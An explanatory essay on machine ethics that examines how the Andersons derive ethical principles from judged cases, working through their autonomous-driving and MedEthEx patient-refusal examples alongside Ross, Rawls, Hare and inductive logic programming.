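# Abstracting ethical principles from judged cases to simplify the choice of right action

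## What is an ethical principle abstracted from cases?

An ethical principle abstracted from cases is a general rule about which actions are preferable to others, derived from verdicts on particular situations and applied to new ones. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and in the 2000s it spread to machine ethics, the study of how the behaviour of machines themselves can be ethically acceptable. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, did most to introduce it to the field. They argue that nobody can list the right action for every situation a machine might meet, but that a short rule can replace such a list, and that a program can learn the rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

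Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, consider whether an automated control should take over from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. This is a dilemma type, a recurring choice whose instances differ only in their details, and those details decide the answer. The car should take control if the driver keeps wandering out of the lane on an empty road, but not if the driver has left the lane to get round an object and the other lane is clear. It should also take control if the driver is far over the speed limit for no visible reason, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital.

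There are two ways to tell a machine all this. A definition by extension lists the instances, as one might define "prime number below ten" by writing 2, 3, 5, 7. A definition by intension states the condition they meet, which here is being a whole number above one and below ten that is divisible only by one and itself. The choice hardly matters for four numbers, but it does for the car. Anderson and Anderson describe each action by five features (preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, preventing imminent harm to people), and in their examples each feature takes a whole-number degree between −2 and 2. The difference between two actions on one feature can therefore range from −4 to 4, which gives nine possible values per feature and 9⁵, or 59,049, combinations for all five. Many of those combinations will never occur on a road,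 but the rest are still too many to review with a panel of ethicists. A list also gives no guidance on instances that its compilers left out.

The rule can be short only if the right action depends on a small number of features. Anderson and Anderson say that it depends only on the ethically relevant features that the actions involve, and that there are probably far fewer sets of these features than there are situations. The colour of the car and the name of the street, for example, don't matter. If Anderson and Anderson are right, two situations that look quite different but share the same ethically relevant features must get the same verdict. If some further fact can always reverse the verdict, no short rule will work. W. D. Ross, their main philosophical authority here, only partly supports their view.

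### Ross's duties and the rule he did not give

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued against theories that trace all rightness to a single source, above all G. E. Moore's view that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. If keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would bring 1,001 units to B, to whom one has promised nothing, then with everything else equal, Moore's view implies that one ought to break the promise. Ross thought that almost nobody really believes this, and that only a much larger difference in good would justify breaking the promise. But breaking a promise is sometimes justified, as when someone misses a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident.

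To fit both verdicts Ross introduced the prima facie duty, a duty that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. An overridden duty does not vanish: the person who breaks the appointment still owes the friend something to make up for it. Ross offered seven kinds, and claimed neither completeness nor finality for the list:

- fidelity: keep promises, including implied ones such as the undertaking not to lie;
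- reparation: make up for one's own past wrongs;
- gratitude: return the services that others have done;
- justice: bring the distribution of happiness into line with merit;
- beneficence: make other people better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure;
- self-improvement: make oneself better in virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: do not injure others, which Ross held to be more binding than beneficence.

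Ross thought people come to know these duties through a kind of abstraction from cases. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four matches, then sees the same with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that two and two make four. In the same way, Ross thought, a person sees that one promise ought to be kept, then another, and eventually grasps that a promise is in itself a moral reason to do what was promised.

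Ross wrote that when an act is prima facie right on one ground and prima facie wrong on another, there is "no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that it is right or wrong on the whole. A machine would still need such a principle. He compared the verdict to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, where we cannot reason from a list of merits and defects to an overall judgement. In his view, we can only study the situation until one duty seems more pressing than the rest, and accept that the result is an opinion and never knowledge.

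Ross anticipated the objection, and some of his replies are stronger than others. He pointed out that Moore's followers must also simply judge whether, say, some amount of knowledge is a greater good than some amount of pleasure. Their view may share the difficulty, but that does not supply a rule. He added that there is no reason to expect every duty to be a duty for the same reason. This is plausible, but several independent grounds of duty are compatible with a rule for combining them. His stronger reason, given elsewhere in the chapter, is that an act is one's actual duty in virtue of its whole nature, and no element of that nature may be set aside unexamined. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify the right act from five numbers. Limiting a rule to a single type of dilemma reduces the problem somewhat without removing it, because much of what might matter then stays the same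 from case to case.

The Andersons consider the missing rule the central defect of an otherwise good theory. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) gives an example. You have promised your elderly parents to clear their gutters today, and as you leave, a friend rings to say her car has broken down and she needs a lift. You owe her a favour. Fidelity, beneficence and gratitude all apply, and they conflict. Ross could only advise you to consult your intuition, which a machine doesn't have. You may have no intuition about the case either, other people's may differ from yours, and you will be tempted to decide that the most convenient duty is the weightiest.

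### Rawls's decision procedure

Ross also held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed a way to use such data. He asked whether there is a reasonable procedure that is strong enough, at least in some cases, to decide between competing interests.

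Rawls's procedure starts by defining a competent judge as someone who has normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, is open to reasons and aware of his own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls did not define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because he wanted to support principles by showing that they yield the verdicts competent judges reach. That argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

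Next he filtered the judgements, keeping only *considered judgements*, which meet seven conditions. The judge neither risks a penalty nor stands to gain from the judgement. It concerns a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one that isn't especially hard, and follows a careful inquiry into the facts. The judge feels sure of it, and other competent judges, at other times, decide similar cases the same way. Finally, the judge reaches it without consciously applying an ethical principle. This again avoids circularity, since a verdict deduced from a principle cannot independently test that principle.

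The next step is abstraction, which Rawls called *explication*. An explication is a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consistently to the same verdict on each case as the judges reached by intuition. Rawls also wanted the set to be simple, since he saw nothing to gain from a separate principle for each case. Definition by extension faces the same complaint.

Fitting the judgements well is only the first of Rawls's four tests for a principle. Competent judges must also be inclined to accept it after open discussion. It must give acceptable answers in unsettled disputes and in difficult new cases. Punishment was his example of a long-standing difficulty. And the principle must sometimes lead people to give up a judgement that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame others for character traits that no choice could have changed. Rawls thought that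 many of them, if shown a rule against such blame, would keep the rule and drop the verdict. He did not expect any principle to pass every test everywhere, so he thought ethics would have to proceed one limited area at a time.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Rawls developed this into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. In the narrow form, according to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a person matches their considered judgements with a small set of principles that systematises them, much as a grammar describes what a speaker already knows how to do. The wide form also considers rival moral conceptions and the philosophical arguments for each, so a principle that fits every judgement may still be rejected in favour of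 a better-supported one.

### What the Andersons proposed

With the computer scientist Chris Armen, the Andersons set out what they wanted from a theory of right action. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, make four demands:

- consistency: the theory never makes one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances;
- completeness: it gives an answer in any ethical dilemma;
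- practicality: people can actually follow it;
- agreement with intuition: its answers match those of expert ethicists.

They had begun with a single-principle theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. Their program JEREMY, named after Jeremy Bentham, rated each affected person's pleasure from 2 down to −2, multiplied the rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added up the results. A somewhat likely outcome that one person would find very pleasurable contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The theory is consistent, complete and easy to program, and JEREMY made it practical. They rejected it on the fourth demand, because it can permit killing one person to save five. Kant's categorical imperative, the demand that one act only in ways one could will everyone to act, protects rights, but they thought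 it was open to the charge of ignoring consequences.

The argument therefore depends on the fourth demand, and a utilitarian who distrusts the intuition about the one and the five has no reason to concede. If one grants the intuition, Ross's theory looks best, since it has room for both consequences and rights, but as it stands it can fail to meet any of the four demands. The same action can be right by one duty and wrong by another, so the theory is inconsistent. It then picks out no single action, so it is neither complete nor practical. A person can also use it to rationalise a choice that any ethicist would reject. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the ideal theory would keep several prima facie duties and add a procedure for settling conflicts between them.

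Their way of reaching that procedure broadly follows Rawls. They find or invent dilemmas in which duties conflict and ethicists agree on the answer, have a program abstract a general rule from the answers, test the rule on further cases, and refine it where it fails. Unlike Rawls, who wrote that there are no mechanical methods of discovering principles, they use inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. Their first trial concerned whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

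In other respects, Anderson and Anderson ask for less than Rawls did. They allow hypothetical cases, which he excluded. He wanted verdicts reached without consciously applying a principle, but they rely on professional ethicists, who are presumably the people most prone to apply one (whether ethicists' intuitions deserve this authority is also disputed). Rawls's fourth test let a principle overturn a judgement, while their program must fit every verdict in its training set. When two cases look identical but have opposite verdicts, Anderson and Anderson reason that, if both verdicts are correct, the description must be missing something, and they look for a new feature or a finer scale of degrees. The ethicists can withdraw a verdict, but nothing in the learning step prompts them to do so merely because the rule would be neater without it. This method is much closer to narrow reflective equilibrium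 than to wide.

A principle can't be learned from cases on which ethicists disagree, so the Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. They expect this policy to be less restrictive than one might fear, because people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat them than on how they ought to treat each other. They add that contested questions such as abortion draw attention away from the many settled ones, such as the wrongness of slavery. The policy seems to conflict with the demand for completeness, but they answer that completeness is a goal to work towards and that a theory should allow for updates as disputes are resolved.

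### The terms, with one example

The method needs a small fixed vocabulary. The examples below all come from one of the driving cases, in which the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit with no visible excuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One instance of a dilemma type, described by the features of the actions open to the agent | The driver is far over the limit; the car can take control or leave the driver alone |
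| Case judgement | A verdict on which action is preferable in one case | Taking control is preferable |
| Feature | An ethically relevant property of an action, present or absent to some degree | Keeping to the speed limit: 2 if the car takes control, −2 if it does not |
| Duty | An obligation to maximise or minimise a feature | Maximise keeping to the speed limit |
| Duty differential | How much better or worse one action satisfies a duty than the alternative, as a whole number | Speed limit: 2 − (−2) = 4. Driver's autonomy: −1 − 1 = −2 |
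| Principle | A general rule that settles, from the duty differentials alone, whether one action is preferable to another | The five-clause rule below |
| Complete | Yields every correct verdict in the training cases | The rule favours taking control here, as the ethicists do |
| Consistent | Yields no incorrect verdict in the training cases | The rule does not favour leaving this driver alone |

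Formally, a principle is a set of alternative clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for one or more duty differentials. Meeting every minimum in any one clause is enough. From six judged driving cases Anderson and Anderson obtained a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if

- it does better by at least 1 on staying in lane; or
- it does better by at least 1 on preventing a collision; or
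- it does better by at least 1 on preventing imminent harm to people; or
- it does better by at least 1 on the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse on preventing harm; or
- it does no more than 1 worse on each of staying in lane, the driver's autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

The fourth clause covers the speeding driver because taking control is 4 better on the speed limit and no worse on preventing harm. It doesn't cover the driver on the way to hospital, because taking control in that case is 2 worse on preventing harm.

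"Consistent" has a narrower meaning here than in the four demands on a theory, and this principle meets only the narrower one. When a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the first clause makes forcing the car back preferable because that does better on staying in lane. The third clause makes letting the driver swerve preferable because that does better on preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, even though it handles all six training cases without error. Anderson and Anderson grant that six cases cannot cover everything expected of such a car, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

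## How does a principle make choosing the right action simpler?

The Andersons first tried their method on a dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. In one case that Anderson and colleagues describe, the patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection, and is likely to die without it.

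The worker has to notice what matters: the danger of the infection, the good the drug would do, and the patient's reasons for refusing. The worker also has to predict what will happen with and without the drug. If concern for the patient's health conflicts with respect for his wishes, the worker has to weigh them. Afterwards, the family may ask for a justification, or a trainee may want to know what to do next time.

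A principle like the Andersons' specifies how to weigh the features of a case against each other, and it makes the choice easier to teach and to justify. It helps somewhat with noticing those features, because it lists them, but someone still has to look for them. It does not help with prediction.

### The cost of weighing and the cost of prediction

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, tries to measure some of this effort. He counts the steps a computer would need to solve a moral problem and asks how fast that number grows as the problem gets larger. He first sets prediction aside by giving an imaginary agent an oracle, a device that returns the value of any action's outcome in one step. The agent can then easily find the best of *n* actions by looking up each one and remembering the best so far. If outcomes have several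 kinds of value, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the agent needs one look-up per action for each kind, so ten actions and five values take 50 look-ups.

Weighing takes little computation here because Stenseke assumes that the values simply add up. Ross thought that nobody has a rule for combining duties, and Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights as too crude to capture how duties relate. If they are right, weighing is hard because we lack a procedure, even if that procedure would take few steps. A learned principle supplies one that is quick to apply. The principle that Anderson and colleagues' program MedEthEx learned for treatment refusals has four clauses with three minimums each, so a machine can check it with at most twelve comparisons of whole numbers.

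The number of steps grows much faster when an agent can combine actions into plans, because the value of a plan need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple taste delicious separately but disgusting together. A bar with 30 ingredients allows 1,073,741,823 different salads, and someone who could imagine the taste of one per second would need about 34 years to find the best. Four possible actions give 15 plans if order doesn't matter, but 64 if it does. These figures apply to an agent who insists on finding the best plan, and Stenseke grants that small problems stay manageable. The health worker has only two options, so this growth isn't a problem in that case.

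But the health worker has no oracle either and, like any real agent, has to infer the consequences of actions from incomplete evidence. Stenseke counts this inference as a further source of intractability, meaning that it can require more steps than any realistic amount of time allows. A principle about duties doesn't reduce the number of steps, because one of its inputs is how much harm the patient is likely to suffer, and estimating this takes medical knowledge that no rule for balancing harm against autonomy contains.

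Stenseke also finds intractable problems in following general rules and in logical reasoning, so rules are not necessarily easy to compute. The Andersons' principles are easy to apply because their form is so restricted. Someone else has already turned the situation into a few numbers, which only need to be compared with fixed minimums.

### Why what people learn has to be simple

In *The Language of Morals*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1952) imagined a clairvoyant who knows every effect of every action open to him but has no principles. He could still choose, but if he can give as his reason that he sought some effects and avoided others, he has begun to form a principle, because that reason applies to other choices too.

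Suppose a man forgets each principle as soon as he has acted on it. He would have to go through all the effects again every time, and would spend his life on questions like whether to step off with the left foot or the right. If he remembered his principles, he could quickly pick out the relevant aspects of a situation and save his attention for harder decisions. So a principle would be worth having even if prediction took no effort, because it narrows down which of the countless effects people need to look at.

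Principles have a further benefit for ordinary people, who can't see the future. Many of the principles they learn recommend actions whose effects will probably be the ones they would have chosen, even if they don't know what those effects will be. For example, a person can follow a rule against lying by knowing whether a statement is false, without predicting what would come of saying it. The Andersons' principles lack this advantage because their conditions are about degrees of harm and benefit, which someone has to predict first. However, they can treat a refusal that will probably kill the patient differently from one that will cause him a week of discomfort.

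According to Hare, teaching also depends on principles, because learning to do something means learning to do a certain kind of act in a certain kind of situation. A driving instructor who could only say "change gear now" would have to accompany the pupil on every drive. Instead, the instructor teaches the pupil to change gear when the engine makes a particular noise.

In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) gives two reasons why such principles must be fairly simple. The psychological reason is that people can learn only so much. If a principle is too complex, nobody can state it in a sentence of manageable length, and if it is more complex still, nobody can learn it even as a knack. The practical reason is that no two situations match in every detail, so a useful principle must be unspecific enough to cover many situations that share a few important features.

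A computer doesn't share the psychological limit, since it could easily store a verdict for each of the 59,049 combinations in the driving dilemma. The practical reason still applies to computers, because a rule tied to the details of past situations won't fit the next one. The psychological limit also matters whenever people have to check what a machine is doing. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, point out that a system can defend a choice by citing the clause that decided it and the judged cases from which that clause came. A person can follow this defence if the clause is short. The defence explains why the machine made the choice, but it is only as good as the verdicts in those cases.

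Hare argued that because the world is so varied, a simple, general principle will sometimes require the wrong action, so people must be able to override it in a particular case without giving it up. Simple principles also conflict with each other. In his example, a father has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia arrives in Oxford for one afternoon, hoping for a tour of the colleges.

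Hare settled such conflicts with a different kind of thinking, which he called critical. A critical thinker examines the whole situation in as much detail as necessary and asks which judgement he could accept from the position of everyone affected. Hare believed that this leads to the same choices as act utilitarianism. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses would always think critically and would need no simple principles. A "prole", incapable of critical thinking, would have to take all his principles from other people. Everyone is a mix of the two. *Moral Thinking* (Hare, 1981) develops this division into levels at book length.

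Hare's view therefore only partly supports the Andersons' approach. He kept simple principles for everyday use and left conflicts between them to a kind of thinking that has no limit on how specific it can be. The Andersons want a short rule for resolving those conflicts. Hare's argument shows why such a rule would be worth having, but gives no reason to think that one exists. It might be impossible to reduce an archangel's reasoning about the picnic to a rule that a person could learn.

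Hare was also more forgiving about errors than the Andersons, whose rule must fit every training case. Suppose a seat belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in the other 5 per cent, for instance by trapping someone in a burning car. It is still rational to wear one. Hare thought that critics of moral principles often make the same mistake as someone who refuses the belt, because they dwell on strange cases and ignore how rarely they occur. A principle should be judged by how large its good and bad effects are and how often they occur.

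Another reason to prefer blunt rules is that people under pressure easily "cook" their reasoning, as Hare put it, to favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of adultery. A rule that permits it when a marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it correctly, but it might do less once would-be adulterers start persuading themselves that it covers their case. Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, doubted that anyone could knowingly get this benefit, because a person cannot feel bound by a principle while regarding it as a mere device for producing good results.

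### Eighteen cases

MedEthEx takes its duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Three of the book's four duties are relevant when a patient refuses treatment: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The fourth is justice. Anderson and colleagues define what the numbers mean for each duty.

| Duty | Trying again | Accepting | Duty differential |
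|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 0, 1 or 2: prevents no harm, some harm or severe harm to the patient | 0, −1 or −2: allows that harm | 0, 2 or 4 in favour of trying again |
| Beneficence | 0, 1 or 2: likely to improve the patient's quality of life not at all, somewhat or significantly | 0, −1 or −2: gives up that improvement | 0, 2 or 4 in favour of trying again |
| Respect for autonomy | −1: does not go along with the patient's wishes at once | 1 if the worker believes the refusal is less than fully autonomous, 2 if fully autonomous | 2 or 3 in favour of accepting |

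In the first two rows, the columns mirror each other because one action prevents the harm that the other allows. Autonomy never scores 0, since the patient's wishes are always at stake, and never −2, since neither option forces treatment on anyone. That leaves three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

The patient refuses the antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the worker regards the decision as fully autonomous. Trying again scores 2, 2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and 2. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives differentials of −4, −4 and 3. The ethicists judge that the worker should accept the refusal because a competent adult should have control over what happens to his own body, even when the worker thinks the choice is a terrible mistake.

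The driving dilemma has three differentials with nine possible values each, which make a grid of 9³ = 729 points. Its 18 cases fill only 18 of those points, or 36 if one plots each case from the side of both actions. The other 693 would require either something that the dilemma rules out, such as a refusal that would be healthier to accept, or a value that the coding never produces.

The coding also shows why fixed weights fail. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The right answer about the antibiotic requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*. The ethicists also hold that the worker should try again when a refusal is less than fully autonomous and some harm and some benefit are at stake. That verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so 4*h* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Together, the two verdicts require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*,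 which is impossible because *a* is positive. No fixed weights can give both verdicts, but a rule with alternative clauses easily can.

### How many possible answers are there?

The count below measures how much anyone needs to learn to handle all 18 cases. It comes from simple arithmetic on the coding, and Anderson and colleagues don't give it.

A verdict table gives one verdict for each case. With 18 cases and two possible verdicts for each, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 tables. If any of them might be correct, finding the correct one takes 18 bits of information, or the answers to 18 yes-or-no questions. The ethicists would have to judge every case, because they couldn't infer anything about one verdict from the others.

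In practice, we can infer the right action in some cases from the verdict on another. If accepting is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any case where every duty favours accepting at least as much. This is dominance, which Anderson and colleagues call a "commonsense inference". Accepting was right for the antibiotic patient, although the possible harm and the lost benefit were both as great as the coding allows. The other eight fully autonomous refusals give the worker just as much reason to accept and less reason not to, so the worker should accept all nine.

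Dominance rules out nearly all of the 262,144 tables, which is easiest to see one feature at a time. With autonomy and harm fixed, there are three cases, which differ only in how much the treatment would benefit the patient. If some benefit is enough to justify trying again, a significant benefit must be enough too. The verdict can therefore switch to trying again at no benefit, at some benefit, at a significant benefit, or never, which makes four possibilities instead of eight. Autonomy and harm combine in six ways, so applying dominance to benefit alone leaves 4⁶ = 4,096 tables.

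Similarly, as the harm at stake increases, the benefit needed to justify trying again can only stay the same or fall. This leaves 20 of the 64 possible sets of switching points for each level of autonomy, and 20 × 20 = 400 tables for the two levels together. Finally, a fully autonomous refusal can't be easier to challenge than a less autonomous one with the same harm and benefit at stake, which reduces the number of tables to 175.

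| What the verdict table must respect | Tables left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 262,144 | 18 |
| More benefit at stake never counts towards accepting | 4,096 | 12 |
| The same for harm | 400 | about 8.6 |
| Fuller autonomy never counts towards trying again | 175 | about 7.5 |

A formula by the mathematician Percy MacMahon confirms the last number. Each case corresponds to a small cube in a 2 by 3 by 3 box, and a cube is coloured if the worker should try again in that case. Dominance means the coloured cubes must pile up in one corner without gaps. MacMahon's formula gives the number of such piles, which for this box is 4/1 × 5/2 × 6/3 × 5/2 × 6/3 × 7/4 = 175.

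Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 128 tables, so a person who doesn't know which of the 175 is right may need at least eight verdicts. Some tables take fewer if one asks about the right cases. Accepting a refusal is hardest to justify when the refusal is less than fully autonomous and severe harm and a significant benefit are at stake. If the ethicists said "accept" even there, that answer would settle all 18 cases. MedEthEx started from four judged cases. Dominance can't replace the ethicists altogether, because the 175 tables include absurd ones, such as the one on which the worker should always try again, even when the treatment would achieve nothing.

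Both the simplification and the rule's compact form depend on the assumptions that only these three features matter and that each feature always counts in the same direction.

Any short rule needs an assumption about which features matter, and the one made here is easy to challenge. The coding covers harm to the patient but not to anyone else. If the infection is contagious, a worker may well think the danger to other people matters, but the three numbers don't include it. Adding one yes-or-no feature would double the number of cases to 36 and raise the number of unrestricted tables to 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

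Dominance depends on the assumption that each feature always counts in the same direction. Some philosophers deny that this holds generally, but it is fairly plausible within this dilemma. It is hard to think of a refusal that becomes *more* acceptable because it will hurt the patient more. In a type of dilemma this narrow, features are less likely to count differently from case to case.

A dilemma with only 18 cases doesn't need a principle, because a panel of ethicists could judge them all in an afternoon and a machine could look up the answers. A principle matters much more for the driving dilemma, which has tens of thousands of combinations.

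### How autonomous is this patient?

Before using a table or a rule, someone has to decide which of the 18 cases the patient belongs to. Anderson and colleagues use three tests for autonomy. The patient must understand well enough what is wrong with him and what is likely to happen without treatment. He must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money. And he must be sufficiently free of internal constraints, which include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that are likely to change over time.

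MedEthEx guides the worker through a chart of questions for each duty. Its designers based the charts on what ethicists know about the dilemma, and each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a level for that duty. The worker therefore doesn't have to remember everything that might be relevant, but still has to answer the questions, and all three tests include the word "sufficiently", which the program cannot measure. Anderson and colleagues count long-standing religious beliefs as compatible with full autonomy, but not a refusal based on a false rumour about the drug. A patient whose religious convictions date from last month, or whose fear of side effects is exaggerated but not baseless, is harder to classify.

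Under the rule that MedEthEx learned, the worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or sacrifice a significant benefit. In two of the nine possible combinations of harm and benefit, there is no harm and at most some benefit at stake, so the worker should accept the refusal regardless of its autonomy. In the other seven, the autonomy rating alone decides whether the worker should accept the refusal or challenge it. The self-serving reasoning that worried Hare can therefore affect the rating, since a doctor who badly wants to treat the patient can rate a fully autonomous refusal one point lower and challenge it without breaking the rule.

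## How is a principle learned from a handful of judged cases?

Anderson and colleagues gave a program four judged cases, and it used inductive logic programming to find the twelve minimums in MedEthEx's rule.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the method with a toy problem. Alice is happy, but Bob, Claire and Dave aren't. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Only Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Alice is the positive example, the other three are negative examples, and the facts about jobs and tastes are background knowledge. The goal is to find a rule that, together with the background knowledge, implies that Alice is happy but not that any of the others are.

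A top-down search starts with a rule that covers too much and makes it more specific. "Everyone is happy" covers Alice, but it also covers the three negative examples. Adding the condition "builds Lego for a living" removes Claire and Dave, and adding "enjoys Lego" removes Bob. The rule now covers only Alice, so the search stops. A bottom-up search starts with a rule that fits the examples too closely and makes it more general. Both searches need what Cropper and Dumančić call a language bias, a restriction on the form a rule may take, because otherwise there are infinitely many rules to search.

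The method can learn relations between things as well as properties of single things. One early application used chemists' data on pairs of drugs to learn rules for when one drug is more active than another. MedEthEx uses the method in the same way to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another. Anderson and colleagues also wanted to assume as little as possible about how duties relate. For instance, they didn't know whether ethical preference is transitive (whether A is preferable to C if A is preferable to B and B to C), and logical rules let them leave that open.

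The method also needs few examples, sometimes only one. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend it partly for that reason, since they consider the scarcity of examples one of the main challenges in machine ethics. But if four examples produce a rule for 18 cases, part of the answer must come from something other than the examples, and the treatment dilemma is small enough to calculate exactly how much.

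### Four verdicts, four clauses

The verdicts came from the project's ethicist and from the work of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on deciding for patients who can't decide for themselves. The first case is the antibiotic refusal. The numbers in the table are duty differentials, counted in favour of the preferable action.

| Case | The refusal | Preferable action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
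| 1 | An antibiotic that would almost certainly save the patient's life, refused for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, refused because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would give a patient with incurable cancer a few more months, refused because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
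| 4 | Safe surgery to remove a large growth from the patient's face, refused out of what the doctor takes to be depression caused by the growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

These are the positive examples, and Anderson and colleagues made the negative ones by swapping the two actions in each case. If accepting is preferable to trying again in case 1, then trying again is not preferable to accepting, so reversing the signs of the differentials gives a negative example, (4, 4, −3). The negative examples add no ethical information and only keep the program from learning a useless rule, such as one that makes every action preferable to every other.

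The language bias allows a clause only to set a minimum for each differential. The lowest possible differential is −4, so a clause whose minimums are all −4 covers everything. Anderson and colleagues print the finished clauses without the steps that led to them, but one can rebuild the clauses by starting with the one that covers everything and raising its minimums only as far as necessary.

Take case 2, whose differentials are (0, −2, 2). The clause must keep covering this case and must stop covering the four negative examples:

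- (4, 4, −3) and (0, 2, −2) do at least as well as case 2 on harm and benefit, so only the autonomy minimum can exclude them. Raising it to −1 excludes both.
- (−2, −2, 2) matches case 2 on benefit and autonomy, so the harm minimum has to exclude it, and −1 is enough.
- (0, −4, 2) matches case 2 on harm and autonomy, so the benefit minimum has to rise to −3.

The result is the clause (−1, −3, −1), the second clause that Anderson and colleagues published. The same procedure gives the other three. For each of the four cases there is exactly one most general clause of this form that avoids all the negative examples, so the cases fully determined the clauses once the designers had chosen this form and decided to prefer general clauses.

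| Clause | Harm at least | Benefit at least | Autonomy at least | In plain English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Accept a refusal if no harm and at most some benefit is at stake |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and any harm is at stake |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and a significant benefit is at stake |

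A minimum of −4 has no effect, so clause 1 tests only autonomy, clause 3 ignores benefit, and clause 4 ignores harm. Clause 1 covers nine of the 18 cases, clause 2 adds two, and clause 3 adds six. Clause 4 adds only the case it came from, because clause 3 already covers the other two refusals it applies to.

### Taught, implied and guessed

Anderson and colleagues see it as a strength of their approach that four training cases produced a principle covering the other 14. Most of those 14 verdicts didn't need a learning program, because Case 1 alone settles the eight other fully autonomous refusals by dominance. The nine refusals that are less than fully autonomous are more interesting.

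| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | Accept (implied by case 2) | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| Some harm | Try again (guessed) | Try again (case 3) | Try again (implied by cases 3 and 4) |
| Severe harm | Try again (guessed) | Try again (implied by case 3) | Try again (implied by cases 3 and 4) |

The ethicists taught four of the verdicts, dominance implies 12, and two are guesses. This split is calculated from the published cases. Anderson and colleagues don't describe it this way, though they do call the space that some of the clauses cover "somewhat speculative". Both guesses concern a less than fully autonomous refusal where harm is at stake but an improvement in the patient's quality of life is not. For example, a patient might believe a false rumour and refuse an injection that would prevent a painful infection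 but otherwise leave his life unchanged.

The guesses come from the third clause. Case 3 involved both harm and a lost benefit, so it shows only that the two together justify trying again. The program kept no minimum for benefit because no negative example required one, so the clause also applies when only harm is at stake. Anderson and colleagues defend this policy as a working assumption. If a region contains no negative case, they argue, one can treat everything in it as positive until a counterexample turns up, and then modify the clause.

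Of the 175 verdict tables that respect dominance, three fit all four cases. They differ only on the two guessed cases:

- try again for both, which is what the program chose;
- accept when some harm is at stake, and try again when the harm is severe;
- accept for both.

The choice among the three tables affects a philosophical claim. Anderson and colleagues write that the learned principle supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to benefit, because any harm justifies trying again, but a benefit must be significant to do so. Harm counts for more than benefit in the first table. They count equally in the second, where some harm alone and some benefit alone both lead to acceptance, while severe harm alone and a significant benefit alone both lead to another attempt. Benefit counts for more in the third. The four taught verdicts fit all three tables, so the support for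 Ross comes entirely from a guess. The article plots the remaining 14 cases as positive ones, which suggests that the project's ethicist agreed with the guesses. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicist's agreement, and the learning step adds none.

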